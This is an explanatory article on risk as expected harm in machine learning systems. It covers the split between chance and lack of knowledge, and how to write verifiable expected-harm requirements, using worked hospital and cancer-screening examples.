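# Expected harm as a measure of risk, and requirements that limit it in machine learning systems

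## What it means to define risk as an average

In engineering and risk analysis, the risk of a system often means its average harm, calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible harmful outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This average is called expected harm, after the mathematical term "expected value". Whoever commissions, regulates or builds a system can require that its expected harm stay at or below a chosen limit, such as a number of deaths per million flight hours or an amount of money lost per thousand loan decisions. Insurers have used such averages for more than three centuries, and nuclear engineers since the 1970s. In machine learning, however, where programs derive their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, researchers already use "risk" for the average of a different quantity.

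### From outcomes to expected harm

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) builds the definition of risk from its parts. Suppose a company runs a small delivery robot on city pavements. The robot's state and inputs lead to an outcome, which here is whatever happens in a year of deliveries. Each outcome, welcome or not, has a cost, which is a number for how bad it is in a stated unit. Varshney's example of a cost is a numeric level of morbidity, and he admits that society measures such things "sometimes with difficulty". For the robot, let the unit be days of work lost by the people it runs into.

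An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 10 lost days, a broken leg that causes 100 lost days is a harm, but a bruised shin that causes one is not. Varshney excludes outcomes below the threshold because he does not consider them safety issues.

What remains is the probability distribution, the list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Say that in any given year the robot bruises someone with probability 0.5, breaks someone's leg with probability 0.01, and otherwise hurts nobody. Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up gives the expected cost:

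$$0.49 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.5 \text{ days per year.}$$

Expected harm is the same sum, but it includes only outcomes whose cost exceeds the threshold. Here only the broken leg does, so expected harm is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ day per year. If $C$ is the cost and $\tau$ the threshold, expected harm is $\mathbb{E}[C \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C > \tau\}]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value and $\mathbf{1}\{C > \tau\}$ equals 1 when the cost exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each harm counts at its full cost, not just the amount above the threshold.

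The average of one lost day per year describes a large fleet or a very long run, and no single robot loses exactly one day in a year to a broken leg. A thousand such robots would break about ten legs a year and lose about a thousand days. Over ten years, a single robot has a 90% chance of breaking no legs, but if it breaks one, it loses an average of 10 days per year, ten times the expected harm. Varshney notes more generally that a system in use meets only a finite number of cases, so the harm people experience can be far above the expected value even when nobody has miscalculated.

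Two papers brought this definition into machine learning, in different words. Varshney defines risk as "the expected value of the cost of harm". Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, a longer treatment of the same ideas, define it as "the expected value of the cost". For the robot, the expected harm is 1 day and the expected cost is 1.5 days. Soft padding that halved the chance of a bruise would reduce the expected cost to 1.25 days but leave the expected harm unchanged, so an engineer who added it would lower the measured risk only under the second definition. Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude events of small severity from safety a few sentences earlier, so their shorter wording is probably loose rather than a rival definition. But if a requirement used that wording, someone would calculate the expected cost, with bruises included.

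The threshold needs the same care, because changing it changes expected harm even if the robot stays the same. Lowering it to half a day raises expected harm to 1.5, and setting it at 100 days reduces expected harm to zero, because a cost of 100 does not exceed 100. Both papers also allow costs for sets of events as well as for single events. A thousand robots in one city would cause about 500 bruises a year. No single bruise would count as a harm under a threshold of 10 days, but the 500 lost days together would far exceed it. The definition does not specify whether to count the bruises singly or together.

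### Why risk is only half of safety

All of these sums took the probabilities as given. Two kinds of ignorance lie behind any forecast of harm, and expected harm deals with one of them. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice: nobody can tell where the ball on a fair roulette wheel will land, but anyone can state the probability of each number. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A walker who meets a grass snake and has no idea whether it is poisonous is uncertain in this way, although nothing about the matter is left to chance. The species has no poison, and a field guide would settle the question. (Some decision theorists argue that probabilities can capture both kinds; Varshney keeps them apart.)

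Defining risk as expected harm assumes that the probability distribution is known. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people almost never know it outside textbook cases with fair dice and coins. Treating a decision's probabilities as known is therefore a simplification, though often a useful one. It is fairly safe for a component whose failures engineers have recorded over long use, but much less safe for a new type of component whose failure rate is an expert's estimate.

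In the robot example, the figure of 0.01 for a broken leg might come from ten thousand robot-years of records with about a hundred fractures, or it might be an engineer's guess made before the first delivery. Expected harm is 1 day per year in both cases, but few people would call the two robots equally safe, since the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Varshney's definition of safety accommodates that judgement. Safety, for him, is the reduction or minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. He and Alemzadeh took the idea from engineering, in particular from Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, who collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four categories:

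- inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it;
- safety reserves, such as building a bridge to bear twice its greatest expected load;
- safe fail, as with the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go;
- procedural safeguards, such as audits and training.

Möller and Hansson argue that distinguishing risk from uncertainty helps explain important aspects of these practices. Möller (2006) makes a stronger claim in *Safety and decision-making*, that several principles engineers rely on cannot be fully explained if safety is only the reduction of risk.

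In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The analysts put the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, and the money could save more people elsewhere. An expected-value calculation therefore favors leaving out the lifeboats. Hansson thinks a good engineer would keep them, because the calculation may be wrong and an error could lead to disaster. A defender of expected values could reply that the analysts should estimate the probability of such an error and include it in the calculation. Hansson doubts that anyone can do this accurately, since the corrected calculation could also be wrong. His doubt seems right for new designs with no track record, but it becomes less convincing as the record grows.

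A system that meets a requirement to keep its expected harm within a limit satisfies the part of Varshney's definition that concerns risk, but that figure alone does not show how well anyone knows the probabilities behind it. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that uncertainty about these probabilities is a concern only where costs are high enough to be harmful. Below that threshold, they consider it enough to minimise the average cost.

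### Other things that people call risk

Expected harm is only one of the things called "risk". In the encyclopedia entry, Hansson lists five technical meanings of the word that are widely used across disciplines, and in an earlier essay, *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he illustrated each of them with smoking.

| What "risk" means | The word in use |
|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not happen | Lung cancer is a major risk for smokers. |
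| The cause of such an event | Smoking is a serious health risk. |
| The probability of such an event | A smoker's risk of a life cut short by smoking is about 50%. |
| The expected value of such events, that is, probability times severity | The total risk from smoking is greater than the risk from any other cause that analysts have studied. |
| The fact that someone decides with known probabilities ("decision under risk") | The odds of disease are so well known that taking up smoking is a decision under risk. |

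Engineers mostly use "risk" to mean either a probability or an expected value, so a requirement that limits "risk" can be ambiguous. Suppose two plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal accident in a year, but an accident would kill one worker at the first and 50 at the second. Their risks are equal as probabilities, but as expected values they are 0.001 and 0.05 deaths per year. A rule that "risk must not exceed 0.001 per year" therefore passes both plants if risk means probability, but only the first if it means expected value. The term "expected harm" avoids this ambiguity. It also helps prevent readers from assuming the everyday meaning of "risk". Hansson cites linguistic evidence that the technical definitions have had virtually no influence on everyday usage.

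Varshney's definition combines two rows of the table. It takes the number from the expected-value sense and the condition from decision theory that the distribution is known.

People multiplied probability by consequence long before they called the product "risk". Rechard's *Historical Relationship Between Performance Assessment for Radioactive Waste Disposal and Other Types of Risk Assessment* traces the idea to about 1660, when Antoine Arnauld and others at Port Royal in France wrote that fear of a harm should be proportional to its probability as well as its gravity. Sellers of annuities and life insurance soon applied the idea. The least an insurer could charge for a death benefit was the frequency of death at the customer's age times the sum payable.

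Hansson credits the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, with introducing the use of "risk" in risk analysis to mean an expected value, three centuries later. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study. Some 50 commercial reactors of the relevant type were running in the United States, and none had ever had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so there were no such accidents to average. The team instead estimated how often pumps, valves and operators fail, worked out which combinations of failures could melt a reactor core, and calculated the deaths, injuries and property damage that might follow.

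The study's summary explains risk more simply, as involving both the likelihood and the consequences of an event. In its example, an individual American had about a 1 in 4,000 chance per year of dying in a car accident, and the country as a whole had 55,000 such deaths per year. That yearly total is an expected harm in the modern sense, with deaths as the unit of harm and a year as the exposure. Rasmussen's team also plotted how often accidents of each size would occur, which keeps detail that an average loses. For reactor accidents, they put the uncertainty at a factor of 5 in either direction on probability and a factor of 4 on the size of the consequences. If both estimates were off by that much in the same direction, their product would be off by a factor of 20.

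Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history written at the commission, presents the study as the introduction of risk assessment to reactor regulation. In 2004, Hansson described expected value as the standard meaning of "risk" in professional risk analysis and reported that some analysts accept no other. Aven, however, includes the idea that risk equals expected value in a list of myths in *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*. Rechard notes that investors often measure risk by the variance of their returns, or how widely the returns scatter around their average. He also notes that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's 1985 rule for radioactive waste called for the whole distribution of consequences.

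### Risk in machine learning

Machine learning researchers also use "risk" for an expected value, calculated the same way as for the delivery robot. But they average the error of a prediction.

The set-up, which Varshney gives in its standard form, has an input $X$ (a photograph of a mole, for example) and a correct answer $Y$ (cancer or no cancer). A model is a function $h$ that turns each input into a prediction $h(X)$. A loss function $L$ compares the prediction with the correct answer and returns a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. When the answer is a quantity, a common choice is the squared difference $(h(x)-y)^2$; when it is a category, one can simply count 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of the model is its expected loss,

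$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)],$$

where the average runs over every possible pair of an input and a correct answer, each weighted by how probable the pair is. The reason for the shared name is visible in the formula: it averages a number for badness over a probability distribution.

Nobody who trains a model knows those probabilities. What they have is a finite set of $m$ examples, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_m,y_m)$, and over these they can calculate the empirical risk, which is an ordinary average:

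$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1),y_1) + \dots + L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m}.$$

Training usually means searching for the model that makes this average small. If the examples are independent draws from the true distribution, and the range of models considered is not too rich, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as $m$ grows. Varshney emphasizes that the examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the model will meet in use, and that even when they do not, there may be no examples in regions where cases are rare. The model's behaviour there depends on assumptions built into the training method. Epistemic uncertainty therefore affects this kind of average as well.

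A perfect estimate of $R(h)$ would still not be an estimate of harm. Consider two models that screen 1,000 photographs of moles. One wrongly refers 20 healthy people to a specialist, at a cost of 1 each for a wasted appointment. The other makes only five mistakes, but every one of them is a missed cancer with a cost of 50. If each wrong answer counts as 1, the empirical risks are 0.02 and 0.005, and the second model looks four times better. With a severity threshold of 10, the average harm is zero for the first model and $5 \times 50 / 1000 = 0.25$ per patient for the second. (The numbers are invented, but anyone who counts errors without asking what they cost can get such a reversal.)

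Part of the trouble is that the usual loss depends only on the prediction and the correct answer. Harm often depends on the input as well. An error of 5 milligrams in a drug dose has a squared loss of 25 for every patient, whether the patient is a healthy adult or someone with failing kidneys. Varshney accordingly allows for a loss that takes the input into account, and notes that it may be severe enough to count as harm for some inputs and not for others. To get from a model's risk to its expected harm, one has to replace $L$ with a cost $c(x, h(x), y)$ in a real unit and then apply the threshold:

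$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,c(X,h(X),Y)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{c(X,h(X),Y)>\tau\}\,\big].$$

Someone also has to decide whose costs to count. In Varshney's example of loan approval, the applicant wants approval regardless of ability to repay, the lender wants to approve only people who are likely to repay, and society wants protected groups to be treated fairly. Commonly used loss functions match the lender's view.

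The difficulty of replacing prediction loss with expected harm depends heavily on the application. When a streaming service uses a model to choose how far to compress its video, no single mistake comes close to a sensible threshold for harm, so expected harm is zero at any error rate and minimising prediction loss is fine. For decisions about parole, treatment or credit, Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that there are often only two or a few possible outcomes and that it is often obvious which are unwanted, so assigning each a harm value is feasible, though contentious. Surgical robots and self-driving cars have so many possible outcomes that they think it nearly impossible to list them, let alone ask people for a harm value for each. They recommend using data to work out how severe the different outcomes are.

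## Separating chance from lack of knowledge

The delivery robot's expected harm was the same whether its probabilities came from records or from a guess. The source of the probabilities matters most when the total covers thousands of uses of one system, because a wrong guess about the system is wrong for every use.

### Two models that each expect ten harms

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models that suggest drug doses, and it will use whichever it picks 10,000 times. Each harm counts as 1. The measured model causes harm with probability 0.001 on each use, independently of the other uses, based on years of records. The suspect model's developers think there is a 10% chance that it contains a fault. If it does, each use causes harm with probability 0.01; if it doesn't, the model never causes harm.

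The measured model's expected harm is $10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$. The suspect model's expected harm is $0.1 \times (10{,}000 \times 0.01) + 0.9 \times 0 = 10$, so the two are equally risky by this measure.

They differ in how far the actual number of harms, $N$, is likely to fall from 10. The usual measure of this is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For $n$ independent uses with a known probability $p$, the variance is $np(1-p)$, so the measured model has a variance of 9.99 and a standard deviation of about 3. The hospital would usually see between 4 and 16 harms.

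For the suspect model, the probability of harm is itself unknown. Call it $P$. The law of total variance splits the spread of $N$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(N) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(N \mid P)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[N \mid P]).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(N \mid P)]$ is the variance due to chance that would remain if $P$ were known, averaged over the possible values of $P$. With the fault this variance is $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 99$, and without it the variance is 0, so the average is $0.1 \times 99 = 9.9$. The term $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[N \mid P])$ is the variance of the expected count, which is 100 with the fault and 0 without it. Those values lie 90 above and 10 below the mean of 10, so the variance is $0.1 \times 90^2 + 0.9 \times 10^2 = 900$. The total variance is 909.9, so the standard deviation is about 30.

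Nearly all of that comes from not knowing whether the fault exists. The expected number of harms from the suspect model is ten, but the hospital will almost certainly see either none or about a hundred.

For any number of uses $n$, the same calculation gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(N) = n\,\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)] + n^2 \operatorname{Var}(P).$$

For a single use, the two models have the same variance, 0.000999. Over $n$ uses, the part of the variance due to chance grows with $n$, but the part due to ignorance grows with $n^2$ because every use shares the same fault, if there is one. Over a million uses, the measured model's standard deviation is only about 3% of its expected harm, while the suspect model's is still three times its expected harm.

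Suppose an analyst treats the lack of knowledge as chance by recording the suspect model's average probability of harm, 0.001 per use, and assuming that the uses are independent. The expected harm is still right, but the calculated standard deviation is 3 instead of 30. The calculated probability of more than 50 harms is less than one in a billion billion, whereas the correct probability, based on the developers' figures, is about 10%.

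A similar mistake can occur with safety equipment. Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but a single fire or a repeated maintenance error could disable them together. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on structural reliability, makes the general point that lack of knowledge can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who models this lack of knowledge as chance may miss the dependence. Ten thousand uses of one trained model have more in common than the three valves do, because they all run on the same learned parameters.

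### Can one probability cover both?

Many statisticians would object to separating chance from lack of knowledge. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something given what they know, whether the doubt comes from chance or from ignorance. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* attributes to Bayesians the claim that a single probability distribution can model uncertainty of any origin, and argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred an old distinction between physical variability and missing information.

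A coin toss shows why the Bayesian claim is attractive. The uncertainty is all chance before the toss and all lack of knowledge once the coin has landed under someone's hand, yet no sensible person would accept different odds in the two cases. The example comes from the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter in which a U.S. expert panel reviewed guidance on estimating earthquake hazards. The same reasoning applies to a patient who receives a single dose suggestion. The probability of harm is 0.001 with either model, so a patient who cares only about that probability has no reason to prefer one model over the other.

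The models differ, however, in how much the hospital could gain by finding out more. Suppose that doing without a model would be as bad as 15 harms. Using either model causes 10 harms on average, so the hospital would use either. Now suppose that an inspection could always detect the fault. With probability 0.9 the suspect model passes, and the hospital uses it without harm. With probability 0.1 it fails, and the hospital does without a model, which is as bad as 15 harms. The inspection reduces the average loss from 10 harms to 1.5, so it is worth up to 8.5 harms. Inspecting the measured model would be worth nothing, because the records already establish the rate.

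Even without an inspection, the hospital could start using the suspect model and withdraw it at the first harm. A faulty model would cause its first harm after about 100 uses, so this policy would reduce the expected number of harms from 10 to about 0.1. It works only if the hospital discovers harms quickly. A wrong dose might show within hours, but a missed cancer might not show for years.

The earthquake panel reached a similar position by considering building regulations. Drawing on work by Veneziano, it concluded that if the estimated average hazard will stay the same over a project's lifetime, decisions should rest on that average alone. If the estimate may change, decisions should also account for how it may change, because an owner whose building later exceeds a regulatory limit has to pay for an expensive retrofit, while a lower estimate brings only a modest gain. Both of the hospital's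 models meet a limit of 20 harms per 10,000 uses today, but there is a 10% chance that the suspect model's estimate will rise to 100 once people learn more.

These results are consistent with the Bayesian position. A Bayesian who keeps the 10% and the 90% separate until the end also gets the standard deviation of 30 and the value of 8.5. The mistake is to combine them into 0.001 per use before multiplying by 10,000. The Bayesian is right about the mean of a single decision, but using one number hides shared failure and the value of learning more.

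### Deciding what counts as chance

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the modeller decides whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Modellers call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatoric if they don't. The distinction therefore depends on the model and on what the person using it could find out.

The measured model might always fail for the one patient in a thousand who has a rare combination of two conditions, and never for anyone else. Its rate of 0.001 would then look like chance only to someone who couldn't identify those patients. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on correcting the confidence of classifiers, gives a similar case. If a model uses only price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month, the outcome appears quite random, but adding the location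 explains much of that randomness.

In the earthquake panel's example, one analyst treats earthquakes in a region as arriving at random at a steady rate. Another models many individual faults with uncertain positions, lengths and stresses. Since little is known about those faults, the two analysts get about the same average hazard. But the detailed model contains far more epistemic uncertainty, so any percentile of its hazard estimate, including the median, differs from the simpler model's. The panel preferred averages partly for this reason.

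The same thing happens with the suspect model. If the modeller treats the fault as a matter of ignorance, the expected harm is either 0, with a weight of 90%, or 100, so the median is 0. If the modeller instead says that one in ten of this developer's models turns out faulty, and calls that chance, the only expected harm is 10, which is also the median. Changing the label doesn't change the mean, or the standard deviation of 30 provided the modeller still has the fault affecting every use. For a count of harms, preserving that dependence between uses matters more than the choice of label.

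Most real quantities involve both chance and lack of knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026), a guide for structural engineers, gives the example of the wind load on a building, where the wind varies by chance but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records. It is reasonable to treat a probability as known when it comes from a long record under the same operating conditions and nothing anyone is likely to learn would change it much. An error rate measured on a large random sample of the hospital's own patients comes close to meeting these conditions, with a confidence bound to show the sampling uncertainty. The error rate among patients unlike any in the sample and the chance of an undiscovered defect in the training data belong under lack of knowledge, especially if one discovery would change the probability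 for every use.

### Criticism from machine learning

Since about 2017, machine learning researchers have tried to build software that measures the two kinds of uncertainty for each prediction, and this work has attracted much of the recent criticism. One complaint is that researchers don't agree on what the software should measure. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on agents built from language models, lists seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. In its simplest example, a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining possibilities would say it is at its maximum here, while those who define it by how many possibilities remain would say it is close to zero.

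Kirchhof and colleagues argue that conversation makes chance and lack of knowledge even harder to separate. A chatbot asked when the first Harry Potter film came out can't be sure of the answer without knowing the country. That uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot must reply at once, but reducible if it may ask a question first. This matters for expected harm because an agent allowed to ask before acting can have different harm probabilities from the same agent forced to act immediately. They accept that the terms are still useful, for instance in choosing training data, as long as writers define them and say what they want them for.

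Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose replacing the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). They argue that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers now use them for, including the randomness in the data, the uncertainty in a model's predictions and the accuracy of those predictions. They instead define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the action that looks best under current beliefs. Its reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower that loss on average.

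The hospital's calculation already has this form. Its expected loss is 10 with either model, and an inspection would reduce that by 8.5 for the suspect model and by nothing for the measured one. But if doing without a model led to a loss of 200 instead of 15, the hospital would use even a faulty model, so the inspection would not reduce the expected loss, even though the hospital would know just as little about the fault as before. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the reducible part has a definite size only once someone has chosen the loss function, the learning method and the way of gathering data. That size is a better guide to whether a test is worth doing than a general label, although people may find it hard to agree on the loss function it requires.

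*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove conflicts with the field's standard measure of it. In the proof, a hidden bit decides the answers in one region of inputs, while all the training data comes from a second region, where the answers are coin flips unrelated to the bit. Under the standard measure, all the uncertainty about the bit is epistemic. No amount of further training data from the second region reduces it, but one observation from the first region removes it completely.

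Suppose the hospital runs 300 trials of the suspect model without harm. If the fault could have shown up in those trials, the probability that it exists falls from 10% to about 0.5%. But if the fault affects only children's doses and every trial patient is an adult, the probability stays at 10% however many trials the hospital runs. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the kind that more of the same data would reduce and the kind that only data from a different source would reduce. The proof uses an artificial problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but test sets often leave out part of the operating conditions.

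People often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Young tested this with groups of eight small networks on a problem where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 in the standard measure. During training, the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because they all learned the same averaged answer, while the true value stayed the same. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that a probability is known. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

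Some researchers still try to separate chance from lack of knowledge. Heiss and colleagues compare an ensemble of classifiers to a group of doctors. The averaged prediction can be the same whether every doctor is unsure of the diagnosis or each is confident but they contradict one another, though the reasons for doubt are different. Their method adjusts the two sources of uncertainty separately, and on text classification tasks it reduced a standard measure of prediction error by up to 15% compared with existing methods. These preliminary results suggest that the distinction can be useful in a program even if where to draw it is partly a matter of choice.

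Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, offer a way to reconcile the competing measures. They begin with "subjective risk", an average loss calculated with the model's own probabilities instead of the true ones. For a suitable loss, this average splits into an aleatoric term, an epistemic term and a bias term, which is the gap between the averaged prediction and the truth. Many of the existing measures are the same calculation with different losses.

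With squared error as the loss and the number of harms as the quantity to predict, the suspect model's aleatoric term is 9.9 and its epistemic term is 900, as in the law of total variance. Its bias term is the squared difference between 10 and the true expected count. That count is either 0 or 100, so nobody can calculate the bias term without knowing whether the fault exists. Splitting up a model's uncertainty therefore cannot show whether the developers' 10% was sensible. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise insist on checking models against outside evidence.

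### Reporting more than the average

These criticisms count against trusting a single "epistemic uncertainty" score. They don't affect the arithmetic of a shared fault, which a report can show without settling the argument over labels. In practice, a report should give the expected harm for each plausible set of probabilities and the overall average, which together take four lines for the hospital.

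| Model | Assumption | Weight | Expected harms in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Harm rate of 0.001 | 100% | 10 |
| Suspect | No fault | 90% | 0 |
| Suspect | Fault | 10% | 100 |
| Suspect | Overall average | | 10 |

The earthquake panel similarly recommended calculating the average hazard according to each expert and showing those figures beside the group's average. Each expert's figure is itself an average, so it doesn't depend on where that expert draws the line between chance and ignorance. The panel admitted that the spread between experts is an imperfect substitute for how the estimate may change in future, because it assumes that one of the present experts will turn out to be right.

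The overall average should be taken over all the possibilities, not calculated from the best guess alone. Li and colleagues describe a structure whose strength averages 50 and whose load averages 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If both follow a normal distribution, the structure fails with probability 0.0027. If the average strength might equally well be 45, 50 or 55, the failure probabilities are about 0.010, 0.0027 and 0.0006. Their average is 0.0045, two-thirds higher than the best guess gives. The panel observed that best guesses in earthquake work are often close to the average, but relying on that for a new system would be unwise.

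Sometimes no one can justify the weights used in the average. If the developers chose 10% only because they had to enter a number, the average of 10 harms has no better basis. For such cases, Li and colleagues describe methods that report an interval of failure probabilities instead of a single value. The suspect model's expected harm would then range from 0 to 100, and the hospital would have to decide whether it could accept 100.

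## Writing the requirement

An expected-harm requirement fits in one sentence with five blanks:

> Under [operating conditions], expected [harm] per [exposure] shall not exceed [limit], shown with [confidence].

The operating conditions are the inputs, users and settings for which the requirement has to hold. The exposure is the unit over which harm is counted, such as a decision, an hour of operation or a year. Each blank needs an unambiguous entry, because a developer who can choose how to interpret it could meet the requirement without making the system safer.

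In an example with invented figures, a model reads 1,000,000 medical scans a year for signs of cancer, and 1% of the scans show a cancer. The model flags 95% of those cancers, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy scans, which is its false-alarm rate. A missed cancer kills the patient in 2% of cases. A false alarm leads to a fatal complication of the follow-up tests in 1 case in 100,000. A health authority might fill in the template like this: "Under routine screening at the listed hospitals, where about 1% of scans show a cancer, expected deaths from wrong readings per 1,000,000 scans shall not exceed 12, shown with 95% confidence."

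### From deaths to error rates

Before release there are no deaths to count, but the developer can measure how often the model is wrong on scans that doctors have already diagnosed. So the developer has to convert the limit on deaths into a limit on error rates.

Of the million scans, 10,000 show a cancer. The model misses 5% of these, or 500, and 2% of the misses are fatal, which makes 10 expected deaths. The other 990,000 scans show no cancer. The model flags 5% of them, or 49,500, and at 1 death per 100,000 false alarms, these cause 0.495 expected deaths. The total is about 10.5 expected deaths a year, within the limit of 12.

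If false alarms stay at 5%, they account for 0.495 of the 12 expected deaths the limit allows, leaving 11.505 for missed cancers. At 0.02 expected deaths per missed cancer, that is about 575 misses out of 10,000, so the sensitivity must be at least about 94.25%.

If both error rates can change, the requirement becomes a trade-off between them. With $s$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the model complies when

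$$200\,(1-s) + 9.9\,f \le 12.$$

The 200 is the number of deaths if the model misses every cancer, and the 9.9 is the number if it flags every healthy scan. Lowering sensitivity by one percentage point therefore adds 2 deaths, while raising the false alarm rate by one point adds only about 0.1.

| Case | Missed cancers | False alarms | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as described | 500 | 49,500 | 10.5 |
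| Sensitivity of 94.25% | 575 | 49,500 | 12.0 |
| Cancer in 2% of scans | 1,000 | 49,000 | 20.5 |
| Every scan flagged | 0 | 990,000 | 9.9 |

The program in the bottom row flags every scan without analyzing it, yet it meets the limit and does slightly better than the real model. It also sends 990,000 healthy people for tests they don't need, but the requirement limits only deaths. The clinics could hardly handle that many people without the fatality rate rising. The authority could fix the requirement by setting a separate limit on false alarms or by counting each needless follow-up as a harm.

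### What a vague entry permits

In the third row of the table, the same model moves to a clinic where 2% of scans show a cancer, and expected deaths nearly double although neither error rate has changed. A requirement that describes the operating conditions only as "in clinical use" would let the developer test the model at the first site and sell it to the second.

Error rates can also differ between sites. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital and then installed where the patients are very different, such as veterans or people in rural areas. Training tends to increase accuracy on common cases by reducing it on rare ones, so the error rate rises at sites where cases that were rare in the training data are more common.

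Narrow conditions can also create a loophole. In another of the National Academies' examples, a driver-assistance system should run only on freeways, by day and in good weather. To stay within those conditions it has to recognise fog, and its fog detector may be a learned model that can make errors. If the requirement covers only good weather, it excludes crashes in fog that the detector missed. A safer requirement counts all harm that occurs while the system is running, whether or not it should have been.

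People also use products in ways the supplier never intended. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, requires people who draft safety standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" alongside intended use. For the scan reader, such misuse might include a clinic feeding it images from a scanner too old for the model.

If the harm is "deaths", the requirement needs a time window and a baseline. A missed cancer can take years to kill, so a requirement that counted deaths within 30 days would allow almost any miss rate. Some patients would have died even if the model had flagged their cancer, so the 2% should include only the additional deaths. "Serious harm" is even less definite. The European Commission's *Article 3* sets out the EU AI Act's list of "serious incidents", and a drafter could borrow its first item, death or serious harm to a person's health. The list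 also includes irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. These have no common unit, so a separate requirement for each is usually easier to defend than a single average.

The unit of exposure determines how many deaths a limit allows as use grows. If the hospitals start reading 5 million scans a year, a limit of 12 deaths per million scans (0.000012 per scan) allows 60 deaths a year, and the model described above would cause about 52 without breaching it. A limit of 12 deaths per year would prevent that, but it is too lenient for small users. A hospital group with only 100,000 scans a year could meet it with a model that finds about 40% of cancers. An authority that cares about both the risk to each patient and the total number of deaths should set both limits.

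Words such as "acceptable" or "as low as practicable" are weak entries for the limit because they let a developer settle on a number after seeing the test results. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. That definition may help someone choose a number, but an inspector can't check a test result against it. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A completed template can supply such a threshold before testing starts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so for now completing the template is mostly preparation.

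Without an entry for confidence, a developer could test the model on 20 scans that show a cancer, see it miss one, and report a sensitivity of 95%. But a model that misses a fifth of all cancers, and so causes about 40 deaths a year, would do at least that well in about 7% of such tests. To meet a confidence level, the developer has to run a test large enough to make such luck unlikely. The confidence level should apply to expected deaths and not just to sensitivity, because the other inputs are uncertain too. If a missed cancer kills in 3% of cases instead of 2%, expected deaths are 15.5, and no number of test scans would reveal it. A 95% confidence level based on a sample also doesn't cover patients unlike any in the sample, and more of the same data can't reduce that uncertainty.

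### Who supplies the costs

The 2% and the 1 in 100,000 matter as much as the error rates, but they are facts about patients and treatment, and someone other than the model's developer usually has to supply them. Hospitals can count deaths by following up patients, but when harms differ in kind, people have to judge how bad one is compared with another.

Such figures can come from asking people or from records of past incidents. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh searched 14 years of reports in a U.S. Food and Drug Administration database of medical device incidents, and extracted the causes and severity of incidents and what the surgical team did to recover. These reports show developers which failures do serious harm. They are less useful for estimating the probabilities in the template, because a rate also requires the number of operations, and the database omits unreported incidents.

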